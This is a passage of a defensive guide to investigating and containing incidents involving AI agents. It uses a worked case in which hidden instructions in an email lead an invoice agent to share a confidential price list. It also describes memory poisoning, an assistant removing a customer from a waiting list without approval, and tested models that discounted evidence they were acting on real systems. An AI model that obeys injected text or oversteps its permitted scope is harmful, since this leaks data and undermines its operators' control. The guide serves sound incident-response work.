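| 1 | Put in the normal queue | Keep for searches |

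The right-hand column covers attacks in which no single event looks serious. SANS asks whether a slow attack along several paths, starting at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, would get anyone paged within the hour. With this rule, three weak signals about an agent with a severity score of 3 can together trigger a page at any time.

The threshold is three to limit false pages. Suppose a company has 100 agents and six weak rules, and each rule has a 5% chance of firing on a given agent for innocent reasons in any 72-hour period. If a single match paged someone, about 26 agents would cause false pages every three days. Requiring three different rules to match would reduce this to about two false pages a month across all 100 agents. Lowering the threshold to two rules for five agents with a severity score of 4 would add one or two more a month. These figures assume that the rules fire independently, so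 a SOC should replay a month of its own logs before setting the thresholds.

Each rule counts once per 72-hour period, however often it fires. A thousand identical blocked probes therefore count as one signal, while a blocked probe, a search for credentials and a cloud key used from a new address count as three. A 72-hour period can connect reconnaissance on a Friday with a break-in on Saturday evening, which a 24-hour period could miss.

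The SIEM also needs rules for grouping related signals. The agents in July worked through many short-lived environments, so grouping by source address alone might have left each group with a single signal. The SIEM should also group signals by account, token and affected machine, and merge groups that share a token. Accounts shared by several programs need separate treatment, because unrelated false alarms will accumulate on them and page someone unnecessarily.

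## What does an analyst need to know when opening a case about an AI system?

The joined timeline of the invoice case shows that the agent shared a price list with r.holm@billing-help.example. The agent's account, the guardrail and the sharing policy all allowed this, but the analyst can't tell whether the company wanted its agent to send price lists to that address. More logs won't help, because the answer depends on what the accounts payable team set the agent up to do.

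The same problem arose in a case the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed in August. An AI assistant had booked gym classes outside the permitted booking period and removed another customer from a waiting list. This achieved what its user had asked for, but the user had not explicitly approved the removal and the assistant could not undo it. A complete log would show the removal, but an investigator would also need the gym's booking rules and the user's instructions to judge it.

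### Case context, field by field

Case context means the facts about a system that its event logs do not contain. The right-hand column shows what a company might have on file for the invoice agent.

| Field | What the analyst learns from it | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Who can explain what the agent is for | Head of accounts payable; a platform engineer for technical questions |
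| Business purpose | Whether the action fits the job | Check suppliers' bills and answer questions about them |
| Permitted scope | Whether the company allowed the action | May share documents only with registered suppliers |
| Model and version | Whether a model change came before the incident | Hosted model, same version since 1 October |
| Tools | What the agent could attempt | Read email, search files, share documents |
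| Credentials and reach | What else the agent or a thief could get at | Key 4c1f for svc-invoice, which opens the accounts payable mailbox and the whole file store |
| Data classes | How serious a leak could be | Bills, bank details, confidential price lists |
| Users served | Whose words can influence a run | Six clerks, and anyone who emails the mailbox |
| Approval rules | Whether a person should have agreed first | None for outside sharing |
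| Recent changes | What was different that day | On 12 November, version 5 of the sharing policy removed the approval step |
| Downstream dependencies | Which systems act on the agent's output | The payment system collects checked bills at 16:00 |
| Safe ways to stop it | How to halt the agent without breaking other work | Pause the mailbox trigger; clerks check bills by hand |
| Provider contact | Who can supply missing records or help | Security contacts at the model provider and the file store vendor |

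The analyst can answer the question from the permitted scope if billing-help.example is missing from the supplier register. The scope has to be specific enough to check. An analyst can verify "shares documents only with registered suppliers" in a minute, but "helps suppliers with billing" would leave the question unanswered, as the logs did.

If the written scope doesn't cover the action, the analyst should record "not stated" and ask the owner. The analyst should also record when the owner answered, because an owner who defines an agent's limits after a leak has a reason to define them narrowly.

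Scope and reach are separate fields because they often differ. The invoice agent needs only the suppliers' folders, but its key opens the whole file store. The analyst uses the scope to check whether the share was allowed, and the reach to see how much more an attacker could have obtained through the same agent.

The method for stopping an AI system should be on file because an improvised shutdown can do harm. Saul, of Amazon Web Services (AWS), warns that killing an agent can corrupt the systems that depend on its work. ExecutiveGov reports that resellers, cloud providers and managed service providers may control the technical records, so the provider contact field should name the company that holds them.

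The case should include a copy of these entries as they stood at the time of the event. If the owner tightens the scope afterwards, an analyst who checks only the current entry would judge the action by a rule that was not yet in force.

### Building the agent inventory

An agent inventory, or registry, holds this context for every agent before an alert arrives. Saul recommends starting from the business function that each AI system supports, then listing the non-human identities that the system creates. These fall into six categories:

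- service accounts
- API keys
- OAuth tokens
- trust relationships between agents
- credentials for data and software pipelines
- secrets used by the software that coordinates agents

For each identity, the company should record how its misuse would affect the business and name a person who understands both the identity's technical side and its business side. Saul suggests starting with one AI system.

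SC Media acknowledges that most organisations have no registry detailed enough to base detection on. Until they have one, it recommends keeping a list by hand of the agents that touch high-consequence work, with their identities, permitted tools and owners. A spreadsheet would be enough for a company with a dozen such agents.

The owner column may be the hardest to fill. A January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals found that responsibility for how agents sign in and what they can access was fragmented (Help Net Security, *Who owns AI agent access?*).

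A manually kept list of AI agents goes out of date when an employee installs a new one, so companies also search for agents automatically. Help Net Security's *Astrix advances AI agent security platform to govern shadow and enterprise agents* (2026) describes a product that reads the lists of agents held by AI platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, looks for the credentials that agents use, and takes data from endpoint, browser and network sensors.

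Each method has gaps. A platform's list leaves out a coding agent that a developer runs on a laptop, while endpoint sensors miss an agent on a vendor's servers. A search of credentials can find both, but an agent that uses an employee's sign-in looks like the employee. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*, which draws on the same 228 responses, reports that this difficulty is common. Aembit, which sells access controls for agents, paid for the survey.

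Discovery tools can also fill in some of the fields. In May, Microsoft (2026) released a preview that copies agents from Amazon's and Google's platforms into its registry. It also announced that its endpoint software would map each local agent to its device, its identities and the cloud resources those identities can reach. Software can't discover why the company has an agent or what the agent is allowed to do, so the owner has to write the purpose, scope and approval rules. A sensible routine is to compare the inventory with the discovered agents every day and have owners confirm their entries every quarter, after any major change, and when they leave the job.

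### How common are unknown agents?

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. In the previous year, 82% had discovered AI agents they hadn't known about, and 41% had done so more than once. The agents turned up most often in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language model platforms (47%).

In the same survey, 68% reported high confidence in their view of their agents. If both percentages cover all respondents, at least half were confident and had also found unknown agents. These answers can be consistent, since a company might be confident because its searches find unknown agents.

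The headline of the Alliance's press release says that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, which this result does not show. The survey asked about past discoveries, and an agent that someone has discovered is no longer unknown. But a company that never searched would have nothing to report, so the true share with unknown agents could be higher or lower than 82%.

The sample is a bigger problem. A random sample of 418 people would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, but these respondents probably chose to take part. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Age of Autonomous Action*, which appears to be the invitation page, describes a voluntary five-minute survey with gift cards and earphones as prizes. People who already worry about agents may have been more likely to answer. Token Security, which sells tools for finding and controlling agents, paid for the project and helped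 write the questions. The survey is fair evidence that many security teams find agents they didn't know about, but it can't establish how many companies do.

Columbus (2026) reports in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* that a Fortune 500 customer of the security company CrowdStrike had approved 300 agents and found 18,000 on its endpoints. CrowdStrike's president gave the figure while launching a product that finds agents. The gap depends on what counts as one agent, since a coding tool on 1,000 laptops could count as one approval and 1,000 agents.

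### When nobody registered the agent

An unregistered agent may be an employee's harmless experiment or an intruder's tool. The analyst should treat it as unexplained and work through these steps:

1. Save the agent's settings and recent logs before anyone deletes it.
2. Identify its account and find out what the account can reach and what it has done recently.
3. Look for an owner, starting with the user of the device, the creator of the credential and the department that pays the bill.
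4. Suspend the credential if the agent can reach confidential data or live systems and nobody claims it promptly. Suspend it at once if there are signs of an attack.
5. Register the agent or remove it.

Help Net Security's *C1 adds shadow AI discovery to its identity governance platform* (2026) describes a process that treats an agent's access like an employee's. The company assigns an owner, puts the agent through approval, reviews it periodically and withdraws its access when nobody uses it. Many companies neglect this last stage. Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that 59% of the 418 people surveyed had clear documentation of their agents' purpose, but only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. An agent's key can still work after the program is deleted, so the key needs to be revoked too.

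A stricter approach is to block everything that is not in the inventory. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies issued jointly, recommends this, according to a practitioner's summary, *Joint agency AI guidance*. The guidance calls for operators to keep a trusted registry, compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or cryptographic key that the registry doesn't list.

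Blocking is safer once the inventory is nearly complete. At CrowdStrike's customer, blocking would have cut off about 17,700 agents in one morning, some of which probably did useful work. A company in that position could start with its most sensitive systems and extend the rule as owners come forward. Microsoft (2025) describes a less drastic option in its own registry, where administrators can quarantine unapproved agents so that users can't find them.

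### Six response objects and Amazon's advice

The inventory describes an agent in general, so an analyst also needs evidence about the specific run under investigation. SC Media's response programme lists six "response objects" to collect before the system changes. Most correspond to advice Saul gave to NIST's May 2026 workshop.

| SC Media's response object | What it holds in the invoice case | Closest item in Saul's advice |
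|---|---|---|
| Prompt and context | System instructions, the email, search results | Logs of prompts and responses |
| Tool and capability inventory | The three tools and their permissions | Inventory of agents' tools |
| Action log with decision trace | Each step up to the share | Agent decision traces |
| Authority and delegation record | svc-invoice, its key, and who set up the trigger | List of non-human identities, including delegation tokens |
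| Output and downstream propagation log | The sharing link, the download, any bills passed to payment | Map of data flows |
| Configuration snapshot | Versions of the model, harness and sharing policy | Model version history |

A decision trace, as SC Media uses the term, records what the agent had available at each step, what it selected and what came back. It doesn't require the model's private reasoning.

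The largest difference is in the fifth row, between Saul's data-flow map and SC Media's propagation log. A company can draw the map in advance to show where information can go, and an analyst can use it to decide which systems to search. Only the log can show where information went on a particular day, for example that the payment system received a bill the agent had altered.

Beyond the six objects, Saul wants a description of how the system fails, including what a compromise would look like when the agent otherwise seems normal. Saul also wants a decision tree for containment that states what the company can isolate and how that would affect the business. An analyst with only SC Media's six objects could reconstruct the leak but might stop the agent in a way that disrupts the day's payments.

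SC Media treats agent incidents as beyond standard procedures, while Saul's abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026) describes the response as the same planning cycle applied to new assets. Most of the objects in the table are familiar kinds of evidence with an AI component, which supports Saul's view. Saul also claims that the teams that respond fastest are those that prepared differently, but this is based on the AWS team's experience with customers, and the slides give no figures.

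Preparation matters most for the configuration snapshot. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity told the same workshop that forensic work on agents fails without a "reproducibility envelope" captured before the incident. If the harness didn't record which policy version was in force at 09:14, an analyst may be unable to find out at noon.

### The invoice case record

The record might look like this at 10:30 UTC, about 75 minutes after the share. The summary comes first because the next analyst on shift may read nothing else.

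```
Case:         1147
System:       invoice-agent 3.2 (inventory entry as of 09:14)
Severity:     3 (authority 3, reach 3, damage 3 since 09:26)
Permitted:    No, recipient is not a registered supplier
Hypothesis:   Injected (likely); contributing factor: misconfigured
Actions:      09:31 on-call analyst removed the sharing link
              09:34 on-call analyst paused the mailbox trigger
```

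The body of the record separates facts, inferences and unknowns. An entry counts as observed only if a named record shows it directly.

| Status | Statement | Basis or next step |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | The file store gave r.holm@billing-help.example access to file 2207 | File store log, link 88412 |
| Observed | Someone at an outside address downloaded the file at 09:26:40 | File access log |
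| Observed | The agent requested the share after it received email 30418 | AI record, run 5521, matched by call identifier |
| Observed | The email's hidden text directs an agent to send the price list to that address | Email text as the agent received it |
| Observed | The supplier register has no entry for billing-help.example | Register, checked at 09:52 |
| Inferred | The hidden text caused the share | The address appears in no other input to the run |
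| Inferred | Version 4 of the sharing policy would have held the request for approval | Policy text; nobody has tested it |
| Unknown | Who downloaded the file, and whether they passed it on | Ask the file store vendor for connection details |
| Unknown | Whether the supplier sent the email or someone else used its account | Telephone the supplier on a number already on file |
| Unknown | Whether other mailboxes or agents received the email | Search the mail log |

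Without these labels, people can start treating an inference as fact as they copy it from one update to the next. Here, someone could easily write "The supplier attacked us" when the company knows only which address the email came from. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University found a related weakness in existing documentation of AI incidents, which often lacks descriptive information about the systems and relies on second-hand accounts. The basis column lets a later reader go back to the original record.

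The hypothesis field takes one or more of five values. "Uninstructed" has the meaning US agencies gave it in October. As National Law Review notes, that meaning excludes actions caused by a prompt injection.

| Working hypothesis | Evidence at 10:30 | What would change the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Injected | The hidden text names the file and the recipient | Another input that asks for the same share |
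| Misconfigured | The approval step disappeared five days earlier | Proof that version 4 would also have allowed the share |
| Stolen credential | None; the request came from the harness's server and matches a tool call | Use of key 4c1f from another machine |
| Misuse by a person | None; no employee started the run | Signs that an employee arranged the email |
| Uninstructed | None while the email explains the share | Test runs in which the agent shares the file without the hidden text |

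The field should allow two values because an incident can have more than one cause. In one set of incidents, Anthropic's models reached real companies' systems during security tests. According to TechRadar, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that the systems were real, which the value "misconfigured" alone would not have recorded.

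Analysts should date each hypothesis and keep the earlier versions when they revise it. "Undetermined" is an acceptable entry in the first hour. Writing "injected" too early could stop colleagues from checking whether anyone else has used the key.

### Hostile or confidential text in a case

The email in the invoice case remains dangerous after the analyst finds it. Microsoft uses AI to summarise discussions during its own incidents, and other teams may have assistants that summarise cases or suggest the next step. If the analyst pastes the hidden paragraph into the case notes, such an assistant will read the attacker's instructions. If it can close alerts or send messages, it might act on those instructions.

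The original email should therefore go into a restricted evidence store, complete and unchanged. Copying only its visible text could lose the hidden part, and editing it would change its fingerprint. The case itself needs only a neutral description and a reference:

```
Evidence:     E-4, email 30418, original message file
Fingerprint:  recorded when the analyst saved the file
Location:     restricted evidence store, case team only
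Description:  hidden text directs an AI agent to share a price
              list with an outside address
Handling:     hostile text; keep away from AI tools that can act
```

A warning label helps people but doesn't reliably stop a language model from following instructions in the text beneath it. The SOC should block its AI assistants from opening the evidence store. If an analyst wants a model to examine the email, the model should run in an isolated environment without tools, credentials or access to other cases, and a person should check its output before it goes into the notes. Analysts who need to quote a link can make it unclickable, for example by replacing each dot with "[.]".

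Confidential text creates a different risk, because more people can often read a case than can access the original data. Case software may email each update to everyone following the case and add the text to a company-wide search index. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop identified the tension between the need to preserve prompts, outputs and tool records and the need to protect the sensitive information in them.

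In the invoice case, the notes can refer to file 2207 by number without attaching the price list. The full trajectory may also contain other suppliers' bank details, so the analyst should quote only the lines that support a finding and black out the rest in a copy. The original stays unaltered in the evidence store, which logs everyone who opens it.

Analysts should never put passwords or keys in the case notes, even partly obscured in a screenshot. They can identify a key by a short label such as 4c1f. If the key has been exposed, they can tell its owner to replace it. Access to an employee's chat history needs to be even tighter, since it may include health or family matters unrelated to the incident. The legal or personnel team can help decide which parts the investigators need to read.

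## What should the playbooks tell responders to do?

In the invoice case, the on-call analyst removed the sharing link and then paused the agent's mailbox trigger. The analyst had to know that these steps were possible, that analysts were allowed to take them, and what to do next. A playbook records that knowledge, but specialists disagree about whether AI systems need new playbooks.

### The old playbook or a new one?

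Citing the Hugging Face intrusion, SANS argues that the standard playbook still works but teams now have to run it faster. When a security leader asked at the debrief whether the response had been the usual playbook, only faster, the answer was mostly yes. Hugging Face's team cut the agents' command channel, replaced credentials and rebuilt servers, much as it would have against a human intruder.

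The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group under the standards body OASIS, says AI incidents need a specialised response framework. Meghnagi and colleagues argue that traditional procedures fall short because they assume that systems behave predictably, that patches can fix flaws, and that evidence is in familiar places. Microsoft's *Create AI Incident Response Playbooks in Sentinel* adds that analysts without AI-specific playbooks improvise steps that vary from one incident to the next.

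Sources disagree only modestly about how much incident response must change for AI. SANS lists several new capabilities that teams need, while Meghnagi and colleagues advise companies to extend their existing programme. CoSAI also builds on existing practice by mapping its framework onto the NIST guide by Nelson and colleagues. Saul takes a middle position in an abstract published by NIST (2026), arguing that the traditional incident response life cycle is proven but that teams must rethink each phase for models and agents.

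They also cover different incidents. SANS describes an attack on a company by someone else's agents, whereas CoSAI and Meghnagi's team mostly describe companies whose own AI systems go wrong. The table shows how much of the standard procedure still applies in the second case.

| Standard step | What changes when the company's own agent is involved |
|---|---|
| Revoke stolen credentials | Little, except that one agent may hold tokens for many services |
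| Isolate the affected machine | The agent may keep acting through other services |
| Copy the evidence | Responders also need the agent's inputs, memory, settings and model version |
| Remove the cause | The cause may be an email or a saved note |
| Rebuild from clean copies | Little, but a clean server can load the same poisoned memory |
| Test the fix | One clean test proves little, because the agent may behave differently next time |

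Participants in NIST's May workshop raised the problem in the second row. ExecutiveGov reports that they wanted containment to be based on what an agent is authorised to do, since isolating a single host may not stop the agent. SANS is therefore right about outside intruders and CoSAI about in-house agents, but SANS is right about speed in both situations. In the invoice case, the download came 12 minutes after the share, which was too little time for an analyst to read an unfamiliar procedure.

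### CoSAI's playbook and the CACAO format

CoSAI divides a playbook into six parts. The right-hand column fills them in for the invoice agent.

| Part | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Incident type | An agent shares data after reading hostile text |
| Detection | The file store logs a share with an unregistered recipient |
| Triage and severity | Score the agent's authority and reach; call its owner |
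| Containment | Remove the link, pause the agent, revoke its access |
| Eradication and recovery | Remove the email and any notes based on it; restore the approval step; test |
| Communication plan | Prepared messages for clerks, managers and the supplier |

CoSAI also publishes machine-readable sample playbooks based on CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations). This OASIS standard represents playbooks as structured data that software can run and organisations can share. Each step has a type and identifies the next step. An action step contains commands, which may be scripts or instructions to a person. Other step types start or end the playbook, run steps in parallel, repeat them, choose between branches or call another playbook. A digital signature lets the recipient check who issued the playbook before any software runs it.

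One step for the invoice agent could look like this:

```
"action--pause-trigger": {
  "type": "action",
  "name": "Pause the invoice mailbox trigger",
  "commands": [
    { "type": "manual",
      "command": "Pause the trigger; confirm no new run starts" }
  ],
  "on_completion": "action--capture-state"
}
```

CoSAI's prompt-injection sample starts with a program that searches user input, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack text. If the program finds nothing, the playbook ends. Otherwise the next step depends on where the text was:

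- For text in a user's input, responders suspend the session and a person reviews the prompts.
- For text in retrieved material, they filter the document or rank it lower.
- For text in the agent's configuration, they take the agent offline.

Every branch then alerts the SOC, logs the incident and ends.

The sample playbook would have handled the invoice case badly. The email counts as retrieved material, so responders would have filtered it but left the sharing link open and the agent's key valid. The playbook has no step for revoking tokens, finding other agents that read the email, or restarting safely. It would also have ended at once if the attacker's wording was new. Responders should be able to start a playbook for an injected agent from the file store's alert as well as from a text scanner's.

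The sample also departs from CACAO as CoSAI describes it. Its type is "incident-response", which is not among the eight playbook types that CoSAI lists, and it uses "decision" steps where CoSAI lists `if` and `switch`. Software that enforces the standard would probably reject it. CoSAI's sample for poisoned training data uses the listed types, so it is the better example of the format. The injection sample is still useful as a flow chart that a SOC can correct and extend.

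### The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA

The October guidance covers the whole life of an incident. National Law Review describes ten practices in five stages.

| Stage | Practices | Examples of recommended steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Organisational readiness | Use single-use infrastructure and a strict list of permitted network destinations; assess risks before a run |
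| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Validation and protection of monitors | Define each agent's boundaries; have testers attack the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Mitigation and shutdown | Keep refused tool calls; stop affected runs automatically; pause similar agents; revoke credentials the agent accessed |
| Recover | 7. Verification before restart | Rebuild from verified copies; replay the incident against the new controls |
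| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Share timelines with affected companies' responders |

The agencies meant the practices for laboratories whose agents work on long tasks with little human supervision, and The Vanguard USA quotes CISA as singling out agents that are not yet deployed and have reduced safeguards. The practices may also apply to deployers, meaning companies that use agents in their business, but deployers have to adapt some of them. For example, the accounts payable team can't preserve the weights of a model that a provider hosts, but it can record the model version and keep its agent's instructions, tool settings and memory.

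Victims get less help, because the practice on revoking credentials covers only those the laboratory controls. A victim has to revoke the tokens and grants in its own systems and search for anything the agent left there. In TechRadar, Mitiga's chief operating officer counts roughly 30 incidents that four laboratories disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. None of the affected companies was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

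The missing identity layer and the exclusion of injected agents also affect playbooks. If a SOC started its agent playbook only for "control incidents", the invoice leak would not trigger it, even though most of the response steps would be the same. The observed action should trigger the playbook, and analysts can classify the incident later. The guidance does refer to a separate CISA and NIST report on protecting identity tokens, according to ExecutiveGov.

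Deployers can also use the allied agencies' *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) lists its main subjects as designing, developing, deploying and operating agents and managing third-party components. The guidance can help a company limit an agent's access before an incident, but it doesn't replace a response playbook. NIST plans guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents, but its road map sets no deadlines, according to MeriTalk.

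### Japan's criteria: observability and controllability

Japan's AI Safety Institute describes an approach called AI-IRS (AI Incident Response System) in its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026). The approach starts from observability, which is how far responders can follow an AI system's data, internal state and basis for decisions, and controllability, which is how far they can limit the effects of its behaviour. The institute presents AI-IRS as an addition to the existing incident life cycle, not a replacement.

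The two criteria produce four situations, shown here with the invoice agent:

| | Responders can control it | Responders cannot control it |
|---|---|---|
| They can observe it | Ideal: they find the run that leaked the file and stop it | Limited control: they see each share but have to wait for a vendor to stop them |
| They cannot observe it | Limited observation: they can't tell which run is at fault, so they stop everything | Unmanaged: they learn of the leak from a supplier |

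The institute recommends stopping the smallest part of the system that it can. In its hypothetical example, an agent that plans production reads a report with hidden instructions and orders a shipment at night. In the unmanaged version, staff notice only after the goods have left, and the investigation stalls because the model's developer insists the model is normal. In the ideal version, an AI system detects the abnormal instruction in the agent's logs, and a policy engine (software that enforces rules on actions) blocks the shipment while other work continues.

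The ten practices favour a broader stop, in which responders shut down affected runs and pause similar agents. Both choices are reasonable for their audiences, because a laboratory that halts an evaluation loses some time, while a manufacturer that halts its planning agent may miss deliveries.

For an injected agent, however, responders can easily misjudge the smallest part to disable. If they had disabled only the invoice agent's sharing tool at 09:14, the agent could still have read hostile emails and approved false bills. They should stop everything the agent can change or send, then restore each function once the evidence shows it is safe. AI-IRS is still a concept, and the institute expects implementation guides to follow. A SOC can already use the criteria to find gaps by placing each of its agents in the table before an incident.

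### A decision tree for the first hour

Responders need a starting point that works before anyone knows the cause, so the decision tree below uses facts an analyst can check in the logs and leaves the question of intent for later.

```
1. Is harm continuing, or due soon?
     yes: block that action, then go to 2
     no:  go to 2

2. Do the company's AI records contain a matching tool call?
     yes:                     pause the run, go to 3
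     no, and records have no gap:  go to 4
     records incomplete:      pause the agent, disable its
                              credentials, follow both 3 and 4

3. Did anything the agent read ask for the action?
     no:                      agent exceeded its scope
     a user's request:        check that user's authority
     memory or stored document:    poisoned store
     other outside text:      injected agent

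4. What did the unexplained access reach?
     the company's account with a model provider:
                              stolen model credentials
     other company systems:   outside intruder
```

The answers are provisional, and an incident can follow more than one branch. If the invoice agent saved a note based on the hostile email, responders would need the steps for both an injected agent and a poisoned store. The tree has no question about whether an outside intruder is a person or an AI agent, because the first containment steps are the same.

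### Steps that differ between the five cases

An injected agent may read the same text again as soon as it restarts, so responders quarantine the email in every mailbox and check which other agents have read it. CoSAI also recommends disabling an agent's tools and tightening its authorisation. Microsoft suggests revoking the agent's identity credentials or quarantining the model endpoint, the address through which software calls the model. Quarantining the endpoint would stop every application that uses it, so revoking one agent's credentials is usually the better first choice. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend being able to cut an agent off from one connected service within minutes, without redeploying the whole application.

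When an in-house agent exceeds its scope without hostile text, there is no email to remove, so responders should first remove the permission that the agent overstepped. The model may not always follow an added instruction such as "never share price lists", but a file store that blocks those shares doesn't rely on the model to comply. Other agents with the same model, instructions and tools may do the same thing, so the agencies recommend pausing and investigating them. If the company trains the model itself, the agencies also call for training-safe recovery, which means that the fix must not reinforce the unwanted behaviour or make it harder to detect in future.

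A company can't pause an outside intruder's harness, so it has to cut network connections and revoke credentials. Disabling an account at the central identity provider may not be enough. *Think of identity dark matter as a containment challenge*, a column in SC Media, cites research by the columnist's own company, which found that 57% of the applications analysed bypassed the central provider and 67% of non-human accounts had been created directly inside applications. Responders need a list of every place where a stolen credential works, including those local accounts. SANS advises companies to actually replace all their credentials before an incident and time how long it takes, and to be able to rebuild servers from code faster than they could investigate them.

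Harmful text in a poisoned memory or document store can outlast both the agent run and the attacker's access. In CoSAI's sample playbook for memory attacks, which is more complete than its injection sample, responders isolate the suspect memory, compare it with earlier harmless records, delete or relabel the bad entries, and reset the agent if those entries affected its planning. They should also block new writes and save a copy before changing anything. A search index may hold its own copy of a document, so they have to remove the text there too. The memory playbook has no step for undoing earlier decisions. Deleting a false note about bank details won't recover money already paid, so responders need to find every run that read the note and check what those runs did.

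Someone who steals a key to the company's account with a model provider can run up charges without touching the company's agents. In October 2026 OpenCode told some users of its hosted service that their keys for providers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been exposed. Lebanon 24, summarising an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, reports that 1.4% of users were affected, and that some reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the provider that issued a key can cancel it, at the account holder's request, so the playbook should name the person who can sign in to that account at night. Responders then check the provider's usage records, set a spending limit and find out whether the key also gave access to stored conversations or files. Every agent that uses the old key will stop working until it receives a new one.

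### Containing the invoice agent in order

Pausing the mailbox trigger at 09:34 prevented new runs, but runs already in progress could continue and the agent's key still worked. The remaining steps would be as follows:

1. **Capture volatile state.** This is information that disappears when a program stops, such as the text in a run's context, open network connections and tokens in memory. Responders use a memory capture tool on the server inv-02, because an ordinary cloud disk snapshot usually leaves memory out. They save the agent's stored notes and its queue of waiting emails at the same time, and keep the copies in the restricted evidence store because they may contain working keys.
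2. **Pause the run.** Responders suspend the harness process instead of ending it, so they can still examine it. If run 5521 has finished, they suspend any other runs on the server and check that no further tool calls appear in the file store's log.
3. **Revoke tokens and grants.** They disable key 4c1f first, since anyone who holds it can obtain new tokens. Then they revoke token t-63a9 and every other token issued with that key. Some services accept a token until it expires without checking with the identity provider, so responders also block svc-invoice in the file store and mail service. A harmless test request with the old token should now fail.
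4. **Pause similar agents.** These include agents that read the accounts payable mailbox, received the same email or use version 5 of the sharing policy. An agent that uses the same model but can only read public web pages can probably keep running.
5. **Search for persistence.** Persistence is anything that lets unwanted access or behaviour continue after the original run. TechRadar's list includes new OAuth applications, published software packages, changes to code repositories, webhooks (automatic messages from one service to another) and notes left for other agents. For the invoice agent, responders add sharing links, mail-forwarding rules and scheduled tasks. The search should go back at least to 12 November, when the approval step disappeared, and further if the mail log shows earlier hostile messages.
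6. **Clean memory.** Suppose the agent saved a note that billing-help.example may receive price lists. Responders delete the note from the live store, along with later notes based on it, and keep the saved copy as evidence. If they can't tell which notes are sound, they restore the memory from before the email arrived and have the clerks re-enter anything useful.
7. **Verify controls before restart.** Responders restore the approval step, give the agent a new key limited to suppliers' folders, and confirm that logging, alerts and the pause function work. They then replay the incident in an isolated copy of the system.

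The replay needs two kinds of test. First, responders should run the agent on the original email many times. If the agent still had a one-in-ten chance of obeying the email, it would take 29 clean runs to bring the chance of missing this below 5%. Responders should therefore also send the forbidden sharing request directly to the test copy of the file store, where it should be held for approval every time, whatever the model does.

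A fix can also break ordinary work. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend regression tests, which repeat a fixed set of normal and hostile cases after each change. For example, after a fix, the invoice agent should still be able to send a document to a registered supplier.

The sequence works only if nothing harmful happens during the capture. The bills the agent checks go to the payment system at 16:00, so someone has to hold that day's bills until a clerk has reviewed them.

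### When stopping harm comes before saving evidence

CoSAI advises making forensic copies before containment, which is sensible when the harm has stopped or is hours away. At 09:34 the next payments were not due for more than six hours, so responders had time to spend ten minutes capturing the server's memory. The open link needed closing first, because an outsider could download the price list at any moment and responders could not undo a download.

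Responders can compare the time a capture takes with the time until the next serious harm. If an agent is sending out a confidential file every ten seconds, a five-minute capture would let it send 30 more. Responders should stop the agent at once, even if they lose the contents of its memory. The same applies when an agent is deleting data, moving money or operating machinery dangerously.

Many urgent steps destroy little evidence. Removing a sharing link leaves the file and the log entries in place, and blocking a server's outgoing connections leaves its memory available for capture. A network block alone isn't enough if the agent can still delete local files. Switching the server off stops the deletion but erases the server's memory, so it should be the last choice unless people are in danger. Responders should record the time of every step, the reason for it and the evidence they expected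 to lose.

CISA did both after a contractor exposed its credentials in a personal code repository. According to HSToday's *Lessons from CISA's Recent Cyber Incident*, the agency had the repository taken offline and saved a copy, which later helped it establish what the contractor had uploaded. It also took its development environment offline and reset the associated credentials. However, files in a repository are much easier to copy than the memory of a running agent.

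### Who may stop the agent, and what stops with it

In CoSAI's example of how to divide responsibility for taking a model offline, an AI engineer carries out the shutdown, and the incident commander, who directs the response, is accountable for it. Legal and compliance staff are consulted, and the communications team is informed. The example omits the business owner, who knows what the shutdown will interrupt. Meghnagi and colleagues count at least four owners in an AI incident: the SOC, the AI platform team, the application's owner and the privacy or legal office. They can't all meet within 12 minutes, so they need to agree on the SOC's powers in advance.

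For the invoice agent, the agreement could be:

| Action | Who may decide | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a link, hold a payment or pause a run | On-call analyst | Tell the owner afterwards |
| Disable the agent's account | Incident commander | The analyst may act alone if serious harm is continuing |
| Pause several agents or halt a critical business process | Incident commander, after consulting the owners | Act without them if they don't answer in ten minutes and harm is likely |
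| Delete memory or rebuild a server | Incident commander | The case team has confirmed the evidence copies |
| Restart the agent | Its owner and the head of security together | Senior management also agrees if severity is 3 or 4 |

Stopping an agent should need fewer approvals than restarting it, because an unnecessary ten-minute pause usually does less harm than a leak. The agencies likewise recommend restarting only when senior leadership accepts the remaining risk in writing. They also recommend shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. A company could apply these automatically to agents it can pause with little disruption. A critical agent could keep its read access but automatically lose the ability to send or change anything.

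Saul (2026) recommends weighing the disruption from isolating a system against the consequences of doing nothing. Suppose the invoice agent checks 300 bills a day and a clerk needs six minutes for each. Checking them all by hand would take 30 hours, or five hours for each of the six clerks. They could finish before 16:00 if they started by 10:00 and did little else. A one-day halt is therefore manageable, but by the third day the clerks' other work would be badly behind. The owner may then prefer to restart the agent in a limited form that checks bills but cannot share files.

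Disabling a shared account can disrupt other jobs that use it. If the nightly backup also uses svc-invoice, it will stop too, perhaps without anyone noticing until they need to restore data. That is another reason to give the backup its own account before an incident.

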